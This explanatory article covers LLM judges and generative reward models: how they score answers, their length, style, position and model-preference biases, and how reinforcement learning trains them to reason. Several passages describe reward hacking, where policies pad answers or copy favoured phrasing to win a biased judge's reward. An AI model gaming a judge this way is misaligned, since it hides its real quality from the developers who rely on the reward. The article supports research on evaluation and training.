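# Generative reward models and LLM judges: does training them to reason reduce preference bias?

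## Reward models, LLM judges and preference bias

A generative reward model is a language model that judges answers by writing an assessment, then giving a score or choosing between two answers. Developers use these models to rank finished systems and to supply the reward when they train new ones. The judge can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its length, its formatting or the model that wrote it. Since 2025, several research groups have trained judges to reason at length before they decide, partly in the hope of reducing this bias.

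### Why open-ended tasks need a judge

For some tasks, a program can check the answer and a developer can use the result directly as a reward. It can run code against tests, or compare the last line of a maths solution with the correct number. A travel blog post or a piece of advice can't be checked this way. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that a rule-based program for grading open-ended answers is extremely hard to write, and that older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text don't work for them either. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for short fiction and health questions, cites Chatterji and colleagues (2025) for the figure that such requests make up 56.4% of real use.

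Developers therefore split their training by type of task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the open language model of the same name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For tasks without a checkable answer, the developers use a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response.

People could do this judging themselves, but reinforcement learning needs a judgment on every answer the model tries, and human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Developers therefore usually collect a limited number of them and train a model to predict the rest. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Labellers see a prompt and, most often, two answers, and pick the one they prefer. This produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected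 answer $y_r$. In some older datasets, labellers disagree often enough to limit any model's accuracy to 60 to 70%.

### How a scalar reward model learns from pairs

A scalar reward model outputs one number for an answer and no written assessment. To build one, a developer typically takes a copy of a language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that produces a single score, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

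$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is high when the rejected answer has the higher score, and it falls towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a reward of 4.5 means nothing by itself.

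*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which a reward model scored a false answer above a correct one. The correct answer, which presents Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, and the same false copy with an added phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has a 50.2% chance of beating the short false one and a 45.5% chance of beating the long false one. If a developer trained the model to prefer the correct answer over the long false one, the loss on that pair would start at $-\log 0.455 \approx 0.79$ and fall to about 0.13 once the correct answer led by two points.

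The formula does not include the labeller's reason for choosing an answer. If longer answers won more often in the training data, giving length a higher score lowers the loss, whether those answers won because they held more information or because they looked thorough.

### Judges that write, and models that reason

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates answers, whether it was trained for the task or only prompted. It can score one answer alone (pointwise judging) or choose between two (pairwise judging). Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) treats LLM judges as a form of generative reward model, because their preferences can also serve as training rewards. Researchers use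 "LLM judge" and "generative reward model" almost interchangeably.

Judges take much longer when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter judge that can either name the better answer immediately or reason first. An immediate verdict took about 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one took 27 seconds.

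A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before its answer, as the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 do. Developers strengthen this behavior through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A preference pair can serve as the problem, with its label as the known answer. Wu and colleagues trained their judge this way with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty for malformed output, and did not directly depend on the content of the reasoning.

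### What counts as preference bias

A judge shows preference bias when its verdict changes with something irrelevant to the quality of the answers. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, test for this by recording a judge's verdict $y$ on a question and its answers, altering one irrelevant feature, and recording the new verdict $\hat{y}$. They count a changed verdict as evidence of bias. Because verdicts can also vary at random, they repeat the judgment without any alteration. They then report the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration and the share that stay the same after plain repetition. A gap between these rates suggests that the altered feature biases the judge.

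The hard part of the test is deciding which edits are irrelevant. An edit that lengthens an answer may also make it clearer, and in that case a changed verdict is correct.

Several kinds of preference bias run together in casual use, and the evidence on each is different.

- Style bias is a preference for length, formatting or tone that the quality of the answer does not justify. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of their own lists; GPT-3.5 fell for the padding in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%.
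- Model preference bias is the overvaluing of particular models' answers relative to a reference such as human preference. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, who introduced the term for reward models, point to Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small open model. It has a win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with an LLM judge, where GPT-4o has 57.5%, although human voters rate GPT-4o clearly higher.
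- Self-preference is a judge's overvaluing of its own answers, and family preference extends this to related models. In Zheng and colleagues' data Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher than human voters did, though they thought the data too limited to settle whether this was bias.
- An author label effect is a change of verdict caused by stating who wrote an answer, with the text unchanged. An example would be a judge that prefers an answer under the name "GPT-4" and drops it under the name "Llama-7B".
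- Position bias is a preference for the answer in a certain place. GPT-4 preferred an answer by GPT-3.5 when it came first, and the rival answer when Zheng and colleagues swapped the two.

The counterfactual test works best for labels and positions, because an experimenter can change either without changing the answer's wording. Model preference bias is much harder to isolate because, as Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023, nobody can rewrite an answer as another model would have written it and be sure that its quality has stayed the same. Researchers therefore compare the judge with an outside reference. Zhu and colleagues use Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each model's rating is calculated from these votes.

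Model preference bias and style bias also overlap, because models have recognisable styles. In one of Zhu and colleagues' datasets, emojis occurred 2.38 times as often in the answers a reward model preferred as in those it rejected. They argue that a preference for a particular model is an inherited preference for patterns in its output, many of them too subtle to list. If that is right, a judge could pass every test for length and formatting bias and still overvalue the same models.

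### Why bias matters more in training

When a judge ranks finished systems, its bias distorts the ranking but does not change the systems' answers. An analyst who knows the direction of the bias can partly correct for it, as researchers did when they adjusted AlpacaEval's win rates for length.

During training, the policy, meaning the model being trained, becomes more likely to produce whatever the judge scored well, including answers it scored well by mistake. In the Schrödinger example, a policy that starts from the short false answer gains 0.01 in reward by correcting the physics and 0.19 by adding the empty phrase. Liu and colleagues picked the example to make a point, and a typical pair will be less lopsided, but a policy produces a great many answers in training and needs only some cases like this to learn the judge's bias.

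Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports it in policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Their reward from the training judge kept rising while their reward from a stronger judge, which the experiment treated as correct, began to fall. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes the same risk when training against a fixed rubric, a written list of criteria.

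A policy controls its wording and layout, so it can exploit a judge's style bias and the textual habits behind model preference bias. The developer can randomise the order of the answers to deal with position bias, and does not need to show the judge an author's name.

### Three benchmarks for judges

Much of the evidence on judges is their accuracy on three public benchmarks, measured as the share of answer pairs in which the judge picks the one already established as better.

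- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, contains pairs from chat, safety and reasoning tasks with a verified better answer.
- RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, contains pairs that often differ by a subtle error, with each answer in a short, a detailed and a detailed, formatted version.
- JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, contains 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

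RM-Bench comes closest to a bias test. Its "hard" score measures accuracy on comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, a leading scalar model in 2024, scored only 46.6% on these, which is below chance. Average accuracy over all of RM-Bench's comparisons has since risen from about 70% for that model to 87.9% for Wu and colleagues' judge.

High accuracy on these benchmarks is weak evidence about model preference bias. GPT-4o wrote both answers in JudgeBench's pairs and in roughly four fifths of RM-Bench's, so a judge has little chance to favour one model over another on them. The rest of RM-Bench consists of harmful requests, where GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. RewardBench also pairs answers by different models, but Wu and colleagues note that its preferred maths answers often put the result in a box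 while the rejected ones use another format, so a judge can score well by recognising the box. They also describe scores on RewardBench as close to saturation. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

### The claim, and four meanings of "reasoning-trained"

Zhu and colleagues mainly study scalar reward models, which they recalibrate with human votes from Chatbot Arena. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they add that generative reward models also show model preference bias, and that reasoning models enhanced with reinforcement learning show less of it. They call this "a promising direction for building more reliable reward models", though they word the claim cautiously and describe the evidence as a preliminary probe. If the finding holds, a developer could reduce bias by choosing a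 judge that reasons, without first finding out which models or habits the judge overvalues.

Whether it holds depends on what "reasoning-trained" means, and studies use the idea for at least four different things.

- Reasoning switched on at the time of use. The model stays the same and the instructions or settings make it reason before its verdict. Step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4's failures in grading maths answers from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20 in a test by Zheng and colleagues, which is a gain in accuracy and leaves bias open.
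- A general reasoning model in the role of judge. Reinforcement learning taught the model to reason, largely on problems such as maths and code, and a developer then asks it to judge. The claim of Zhu and colleagues rests on models of this type, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They differ from other judges in much besides their reasoning, including size and training data.
- Reinforcement learning on judging itself. The judge of Wu and colleagues, trained on 20,000 preference pairs, is an example. Its reward depends on agreement with the labels, so if the labels favour long answers, the training can teach that preference along with everything else.
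- Training against named biases. Here the developer chooses a bias in advance, for instance length or authorship, and builds the data or the reward so that a judge does badly if it gives in to it.

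## How a generative reward model turns text into a score

A judge produces text, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for every answer. To turn the text into a reward, a developer decides what input the judge gets, which criteria it applies, how to convert its verdict into a number, and how many verdicts to combine. Developers face these decisions regardless of how the judge learned to reason, and each decision can allow an irrelevant feature of an answer to affect the reward.

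Suppose a user asks for a short email to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the policy writes several drafts.

### The prompt and the criteria

The judge receives the user's instruction, one or more candidate answers and directions for judging them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a brief pairwise prompt, which gives the judge the instruction and two responses and tells it to propose its own rubric and pick the better response. *EvoRS* (2026) uses a much more detailed pointwise prompt, which supplies the rubric, tells the judge to score each item between 0 and 1, and describes each band of scores. The band from 0.55 to 0.70, for instance, is for work that is "adequate but generic, thin, or uneven". Generic answers should usually score no more than 0.65, and a score above 0.84 requires strong craft, insight, grounding or effect on the reader.

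Directions like these can themselves favour a style. Craft and effect on the reader are part of a short story's quality, but they matter little in the boiler email, where a judge following the same directions could mark down a plain draft that does everything the user wanted.

It also matters when the judge writes its criteria. A judge that proposes a rubric after reading both drafts may add a criterion about layout only because one draft has bold headings. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem with pointwise judging: if the judge writes new criteria for every answer, the scores aren't comparable because each answer is measured against a different list. They had Qwen3-Max, a large general model, score answers one at a time under three sets of instructions, and measured its accuracy.

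| Criteria | RewardBench (2 answers per query) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None requested | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Written from the query and the answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Written from the query alone | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

Hiding the answer while the judge wrote its criteria added 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points, and the gain was larger on benchmarks with more answers per query. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this pattern is suggestive at most. RM-Bench varies the style of its answers, so part of the gain there could come from criteria that an answer's style didn't influence.

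Hu and colleagues then trained CE-RM-4B, a four-billion-parameter judge, to work this way. It writes criteria based on the query, scores the answer on each one, and then gives an overall score. It may also adjust the overall score for something the criteria missed. This helps when an answer has an unexpected strength, but it also gives an attractive layout another way to raise the score.

Even with the answers hidden, the score depends heavily on which criteria the judge writes. When CE-RM-4B scored the same answer four times with one set of criteria, the scores had an average variance of 0.18. When it wrote new criteria each time, the variance was 0.44. Using one set for a whole group of drafts removes this noise from the comparison between them. But if that set rewards elaborate structure, it does so for every draft in the group.

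### What the judge writes before its verdict

Once the criteria are settled, the judge writes its rationale. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) break rationales into units, each with a principle, a judgment on it and a verdict for that principle alone. In a unit about the boiler email, the principle might be completeness, the judgment that draft B has no request for a repair date, and the verdict that draft A is better on this point. An ordinary rationale in their data has three to five units.

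They extend a rationale in two ways. To add breadth, they sample several rationales for the same pair, pool the units, merge duplicates and drop the least frequent principles. To add depth, they have a model first solve the task itself, then use its solution to rewrite the judgments on at most three principles. They trained versions of one eight-billion-parameter model to imitate each kind of rationale, then trained each version further by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the verdict. For the mixed version, they used broad rationales for questions of preference and deep ones for questions with a correct answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five benchmarks.

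| Rationales | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that breadth suits preference tasks, depth suits correctness tasks, and a mismatch lowers accuracy. Their results after imitation alone are consistent with this. But after reinforcement learning, the deep version matched the broad one on preference tasks and beat it by 6.2 points on correctness tasks, so the remaining evidence for breadth is that the mixed version scored highest.

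The two kinds of rationale also can let style affect the score in different ways. Ordinary rationales, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, often discuss fluency, professional tone or formatting without checking the logic. A judge that has worked out its own solution can check a polished wrong answer against it, but the boiler email has no solution to work out. Breadth adds more principles, which are likely to include clarity and tone. Merging offers little protection, because a preference for tidy layout that appears in most of the sampled rationales will remain in the merged one.

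### Reading a score for one answer

The simplest way to get a score from a pointwise verdict is to search the judge's text for a number. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, describes a judge that gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10. If three attempts produce no readable score, the answer gets a 5, so an answer that deserved a 2 gains three points.

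Such failures can be common enough to lower a judge's accuracy. When Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) limited their judge to 4,096 tokens (the word pieces in which a model writes) in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 88.3% to 83.7% because some rationales were cut off before the verdict. If longer drafts lead to longer rationales, their verdicts will be missing more often, and the rule for missing verdicts will then reward or penalize length.

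Whole-number scores also produce many ties, but Hu and colleagues found that with steps of 0.1, scores often did not match the evidence in the rationale. They chose a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps as a compromise.

A developer can get a finer score from the judge's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At the point where the judge is about to write its score, the developer can read off the probability $p(x)$ of each score $x$ and calculate the expected score:

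$$s = \sum_x x \cdot p(x)$$

If the judge assigns a draft probabilities of 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, the expected score is $6 \times 0.2 + 7 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 0.3 = 7.1$.

The extra detail includes the judge's small biases. Suppose that adding bold headings to this draft moves 0.1 of the probability from a score of 6 to a score of 8. The expected score rises to 7.3, although 7 is still the most likely verdict. A bias test that records only the most likely verdict would miss this effect, while a policy trained on expected scores would gain 0.2 for every draft with headings. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on models that carry out tasks with tools, instead converts its rubric-based rewards to 0 or 1. A small bias then usually has no effect, but it determines the whole reward for an answer close to the threshold.

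The idea of reading rewards from probabilities goes back to *Generative Verifiers* (2024). In the version *RMGAP* describes, the judge decides whether an answer is good based on relevance and factuality, and the score is the average log-probability of the tokens that spell "YES". Hu and colleagues place *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan et al., 2024) in an early line of work that trained judges on pairs of written evaluations, one correct and one incorrect.

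Written reasoning makes the probabilities less informative. Once a rationale concludes that the draft deserves a 7, the judge assigns nearly all the probability to 7, which hides the uncertainty that existed before the rationale. To recover that uncertainty, a developer has to sample several rationales and average their scores.

### Turning comparisons into rewards for a group

A pairwise verdict establishes which of two drafts is better, but GRPO needs a reward for each draft in a group. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the most thorough solution. The judge compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and each answer's reward is its average result. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times, from 0 to 2, that answer $i$ beats answer $j$, then the reward in a group of $n$ answers is

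$$r_i = \frac{1}{2(n-1)} \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}.$$

Four drafts of the boiler email make six pairs and twelve comparisons, six for each draft. The wins might fall like this:

| Draft | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| B | 0 | – | 2 | 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 2 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1/6 = 0.17 |

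A and C each won one of their two comparisons, so the verdict changed when they swapped places, because of position bias or chance. Counting both orders makes this a draw. GRPO then subtracts the group's average of 0.5 from each score, which makes A more likely in future and D less likely, and leaves B and C about as likely as before.

Now suppose D contains padding that biases the judge in its favor, so D beats B in both orders and C in one. D's win rate rises to 0.50, while those of B and C drop to 0.33. Because of the padding, D avoids a penalty and B and C receive one, even though their text hasn't changed. In pointwise judging, B and C would keep their scores, but D's higher score would raise the group average that GRPO subtracts, so they would still be worse off.

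Win rates within a group also lack a fixed standard, since four poor drafts and four good ones both average 0.5. Developers can set one by comparing every draft with the same reference answer. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the judge outputs its confidence that the policy's answer beats the reference, and the developers convert this into a Bradley-Terry win rate. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model for images and text, takes its reference answers from a more capable teacher model. This choice could introduce model preference bias, because if the judge scores the teacher's phrasing too highly, the policy can raise its win rate by copying it.

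*Think-RM* (2025) works directly with pairwise results and gives less weight to verdicts with longer reasoning. It divides the result, plus or minus 1, by the number of tokens in the rationale, on the view that long reasoning often indicates a close call. A verdict after 200 tokens therefore counts four times as much as one after 800. This may often be sensible, but a rationale can also be long because the drafts are long, in which case clear wins count for too little.

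### The cost of judging, and the ring

Comparing all pairs quickly becomes expensive, because the number of calls to the judge grows with the square of the group's size.

| Scheme | Calls for $n$ answers | 16 answers | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, or one comparison with a fixed reference | $n$ | 16 | 32 |
| Ring | $n$ | 16 | 32 |
| One answer as pivot, both orders | $2(n-1)$ | 30 | 62 |
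| All pairs, one order | $n(n-1)/2$ | 120 | 496 |
| All pairs, both orders | $n(n-1)$ | 240 | 992 |

Wu and colleagues measured 27 seconds for a reasoned verdict. At that rate, 240 calls for one prompt would take 108 minutes if run one at a time, and 16 calls would take about seven. Developers run many calls at once, but this requires enough hardware. *AgentOmnia* describes reward computation by generative models as a main bottleneck in training, and its developers save time by sending each answer to the judge as soon as the policy finishes it. A comparison between two of the policy's answers has to wait for both.

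*Reasoning over mathematical objects* offers the pivot scheme as an option that takes less compute. The developer picks one answer at random as the pivot and has the judge compare every other answer with it, in both orders. If the pivot is very weak, nearly all the other answers will beat it and their rewards will hardly differ.

In a ring, the judge compares each answer with the next one, and the last with the first. NVIDIA describes this scheme in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of its open models. Raj and colleagues adopted it in an experimental branch of their model for English and eight Indian languages. Both groups sample 16 answers per prompt, so the ring takes 16 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120. NVIDIA uses 128 prompts in each training step, so the ring reduces the number of judge calls per step from 15,360 to 2,048.

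Each answer in the ring has only two matches, and a plain count of wins would be very crude. A good draft that sat between two excellent ones would get nothing. The judges in both projects therefore also give every answer a helpfulness score. In NVIDIA's version the helpfulness scores, $s_i$ and $s_j$, run from 1 to 5. A ranking score $s_r$ runs from 1, when the first answer is far better, to 6, when the second is. An answer's reward is the average of its scores from its two matches. If two answers tie on helpfulness, the ranking separates them:

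$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

The ranking scale has no middle value, so the judge must favor one draft. If it gives two drafts a 4 each and a ranking of 3, the first ends up with 4.5 and the second with 3.5. Even the weakest preference therefore creates a one-point gap, as large as the gap between helpfulness ratings of 4 and 3. Raj and colleagues value the forced ranking because it prevents groups in which every answer has the same reward, which would give GRPO no training signal. But when two drafts are equally helpful, a bold heading can be enough to create a one-point gap in that comparison.

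The ring places every answer once in the first position and once in the second. Raj and colleagues say this cancels position bias, which would be true if going first added the same bonus in every match, since every answer's average would rise equally. But position may well matter more when two answers are close, and each answer meets different opponents in its two matches. An answer that goes first in a close match could therefore gain more than one that goes first in a one-sided match. Judging each pair in both orders avoids this problem but requires twice as many judgments.

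### Voting over several judgments

A judge that samples its text can reach different verdicts on the same drafts. Developers reduce this variation by judging several times and combining the results. When Hu and colleagues averaged CE-RM-4B's scores across samples, its mean accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 77.4% with one sample to 79.2% with two and 80.2% with four. They attribute the gain mainly to averaging breaking ties, which are common with pointwise scores on a coarse scale. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports results for a majority vote among five independent judgments.

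Voting helps only with errors that vary from sample to sample. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of choosing the better of two drafts, independently each time. A majority of five will choose correctly 84% of the time. But if the worse draft is padded, and the padding lowers the judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the biased verdict more likely. Averaging the five verdicts still gives the better draft 40% of the credit on average, so it neither increases nor reduces the bias.

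### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

Sampling more rationales raises the cost again, and some pairs may need no rationale at all. Wu and colleagues combine scalar-style and generative scoring in one model. Their judge first assigns probabilities to the tokens "A" and "B", as the names of the two answers, and often the verdict ends there. It writes out its reasoning only if two measures of confidence are both low:

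- the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B", which is small when the judge hardly favours either;
- the average of $-\log p$ over the most probable tokens other than "A" and "B", which is low when the judge gives noticeable probability to words that are not verdicts.

Each measure's threshold is its average on the training pairs that the quick judgment got right. When both measures fall below their thresholds, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt. The model has been trained to write out its reasoning when the prompt contains that word.

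The combined judge averaged 84.3% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 84.2% when the same model always reasoned and 77.6% when it never did. It used 22.5% fewer tokens than constant reasoning. The savings ranged from 39.1% on RewardBench to 6.2% on the much harder JudgeBench, so the rule reserves most of the reasoning for difficult pairs.

If bold headings make the quick judgment confidently favor the wrong draft, the judge never writes the reasoning that might have corrected it. The RM-Bench results suggest that this is not very common. Accuracy was 80.3% with quick verdicts alone, 88.2% when the judge always reasoned, and 87.9% when it reasoned only if unsure, so selective reasoning kept nearly all of the benefit. But these are averages over all of RM-Bench's comparisons, and confident errors could be more common in those where the wrong answer looks better.

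### What developers report

By 2026, developers regularly used generative reward models to train models for open-ended tasks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds criteria of this kind in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document their practice only partly. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which describes a model for business use, separates checkable tasks from open-ended ones, as *Step 3.5 Flash* does.

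Developers disagree about how many pairs of answers to compare. *Nemotron 3 Nano* rejected comparing all pairs for each prompt because it took too much computation. A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, returned to comparing all pairs to get high-quality training signals.

They also disagree about whether to keep older reward models. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. According to its developers, a policy can exploit superficial patterns more easily in outcome reward models than in generative ones, but generative models' scores vary more from one judgment to the next. Averaging can reduce that variation but requires more calls.

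DeepSeek has dropped scalar reward models from this stage of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a generative reward model that uses rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself acts as the judge and learns both roles together. The developers say that this gives very robust scores and needs few human annotations. However, the model might favor its own answers when judging them. If it gave them all the same bonus, the bonus would do no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score. A preference for answers that sound most like its usual writing would remain after the subtraction, because some answers in the group would sound more like that than others.

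## How reinforcement learning trains a judge to reason

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a judge when its verdict matches a label, regardless of why the labeller chose that label. The judge can therefore get the reward by assessing quality or by relying on any other feature that correlates with the labels.

### One training step

Suppose a labeller compared two drafts of the email to the landlord and marked A, the shorter one, as better than B. A training step on this pair has four parts.

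1. The judge receives the instruction and both drafts, and writes several rationales, each with a verdict. It samples its words at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program reads the verdict of each attempt and compares it with the label. Choosing A earns a reward of 1, and choosing B earns 0.
3. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how well each attempt did compared with the others.
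4. The program adjusts the judge's weights to make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of the others less likely.

The advantage of attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If A is correct and three of four attempts choose it, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73, so GRPO gives the most weight to a rare result. If all four attempts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

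The update itself is cautious. Let $g$ be the probability of a token under the updated judge, divided by its probability under the judge that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(g\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(g,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

minus a penalty that grows as the judge drifts away from a reference copy of itself. The clip function limits $g$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt by more than 20% brings no further gain.

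Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, as *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains for its own judge. If a rationale reaches the right verdict by praising the draft's tone, the update reinforces the praise along with the verdict. Over thousands of pairs, the effects of updates on remarks unrelated to the labels should roughly cancel out, while remarks that correlate with the labels will stay, whether or not they are good reasons.

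### Rewards for choices and for scores

For a pairwise judge, the usual reward is the one in the example. With $l$ as the label and $\hat{l}$ as the verdict,

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Some developers use rewards of +1 and −1 instead. GRPO's normalisation removes the difference. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, which gives the same advantages of +0.58 and −1.73.

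A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so it cannot have a position bias. A developer can still train it on pairs of answers. *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward, which is 1 if the preferred answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise.

If the data include a target score $s^*$ for each answer, the developer can use a squared-error reward:

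$$R = -(s - s^*)^2$$

Suppose the target is 8 and four attempts give scores of 8, 7, 7 and 4. The rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −16, and the advantages are about +0.68, +0.53, +0.53 and −1.73. The one bad miss leaves little difference between the advantages for an exact score and a close one. A larger obstacle is that an ordinary preference pair records only which answer was preferred, not a target score.

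### Four recipes from 2025

Four projects from April and May 2025 trained judges in this way, with different data and preparation. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning alone on small models. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) first taught half of its judges to imitate rationales from stronger models. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) used synthetic pairs as training data. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles for each question before it scores the answers.

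| | JudgeLRM | RM-R1 | J1 | DeepSeek-GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for reinforcement learning | 100,000 pairs scored by GPT-4 | Part of a public set of 80,000 pairs, plus code and maths pairs | 22,000 synthetic pairs | 237,000 samples |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3 and 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Instruct, or Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7 to 32 billion | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 Instruct, 8 and 70 billion | Gemma-2, 27 billion |
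| Preparation | None | Distillation from models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the Qwen2.5-Instruct versions | None | Fine-tuning on filtered samples of judgments |
| Reward | Graded, for the order and closeness of two scores | +1 or −1 for the verdict | 0 or 1 for the verdict, with a reward for being right in both orders | +1 if the best answer gets the top score, otherwise −1 |
| Main result | F1 of 75.1 on PandaLM; DeepSeek-R1 has 72.5 | 81.5% on average over three benchmarks; best scalar model 78.8% | 69.6% on PPE; same model before training 65.8% | 62.2% on PPE, or 65.2% with 32 samples and a second model to guide the vote |

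PandaLM is a set of about 1,000 human-labeled comparisons. F1 is a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena and pairs of answers for which a program can check which is better.

The training labels come from different sources. JudgeLRM learned from GPT-4's scores. Its prompt includes the instruction "Avoid order, length, style or other bias", but if GPT-4 overvalued long answers, a judge that followed this instruction would earn less reward than one that ignored it. Whitehouse and colleagues created their labels without labellers. For 17,000 real user requests, they had a model slightly alter the request and answer the altered version, so that answer was by construction a worse response to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected answers were those with a wrong result.

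Labels also shape the judge during RM-R1's preparation, when the stronger model is given the winning answer and writes a rationale to justify the choice. If length decided the label, the rationale has to cite some other merit in the long answer or present its length as thoroughness. Liu, Wang and colleagues found a related problem in preparing DeepSeek-GRM. They had models judge each example several times, then discarded wrong judgments and examples that every attempt got right. For examples that the models kept getting wrong, they put the correct choice in the prompt, and some of the resulting critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. They give this as a reason to add reinforcement learning, in which the judge has to reach the verdict without the hint.

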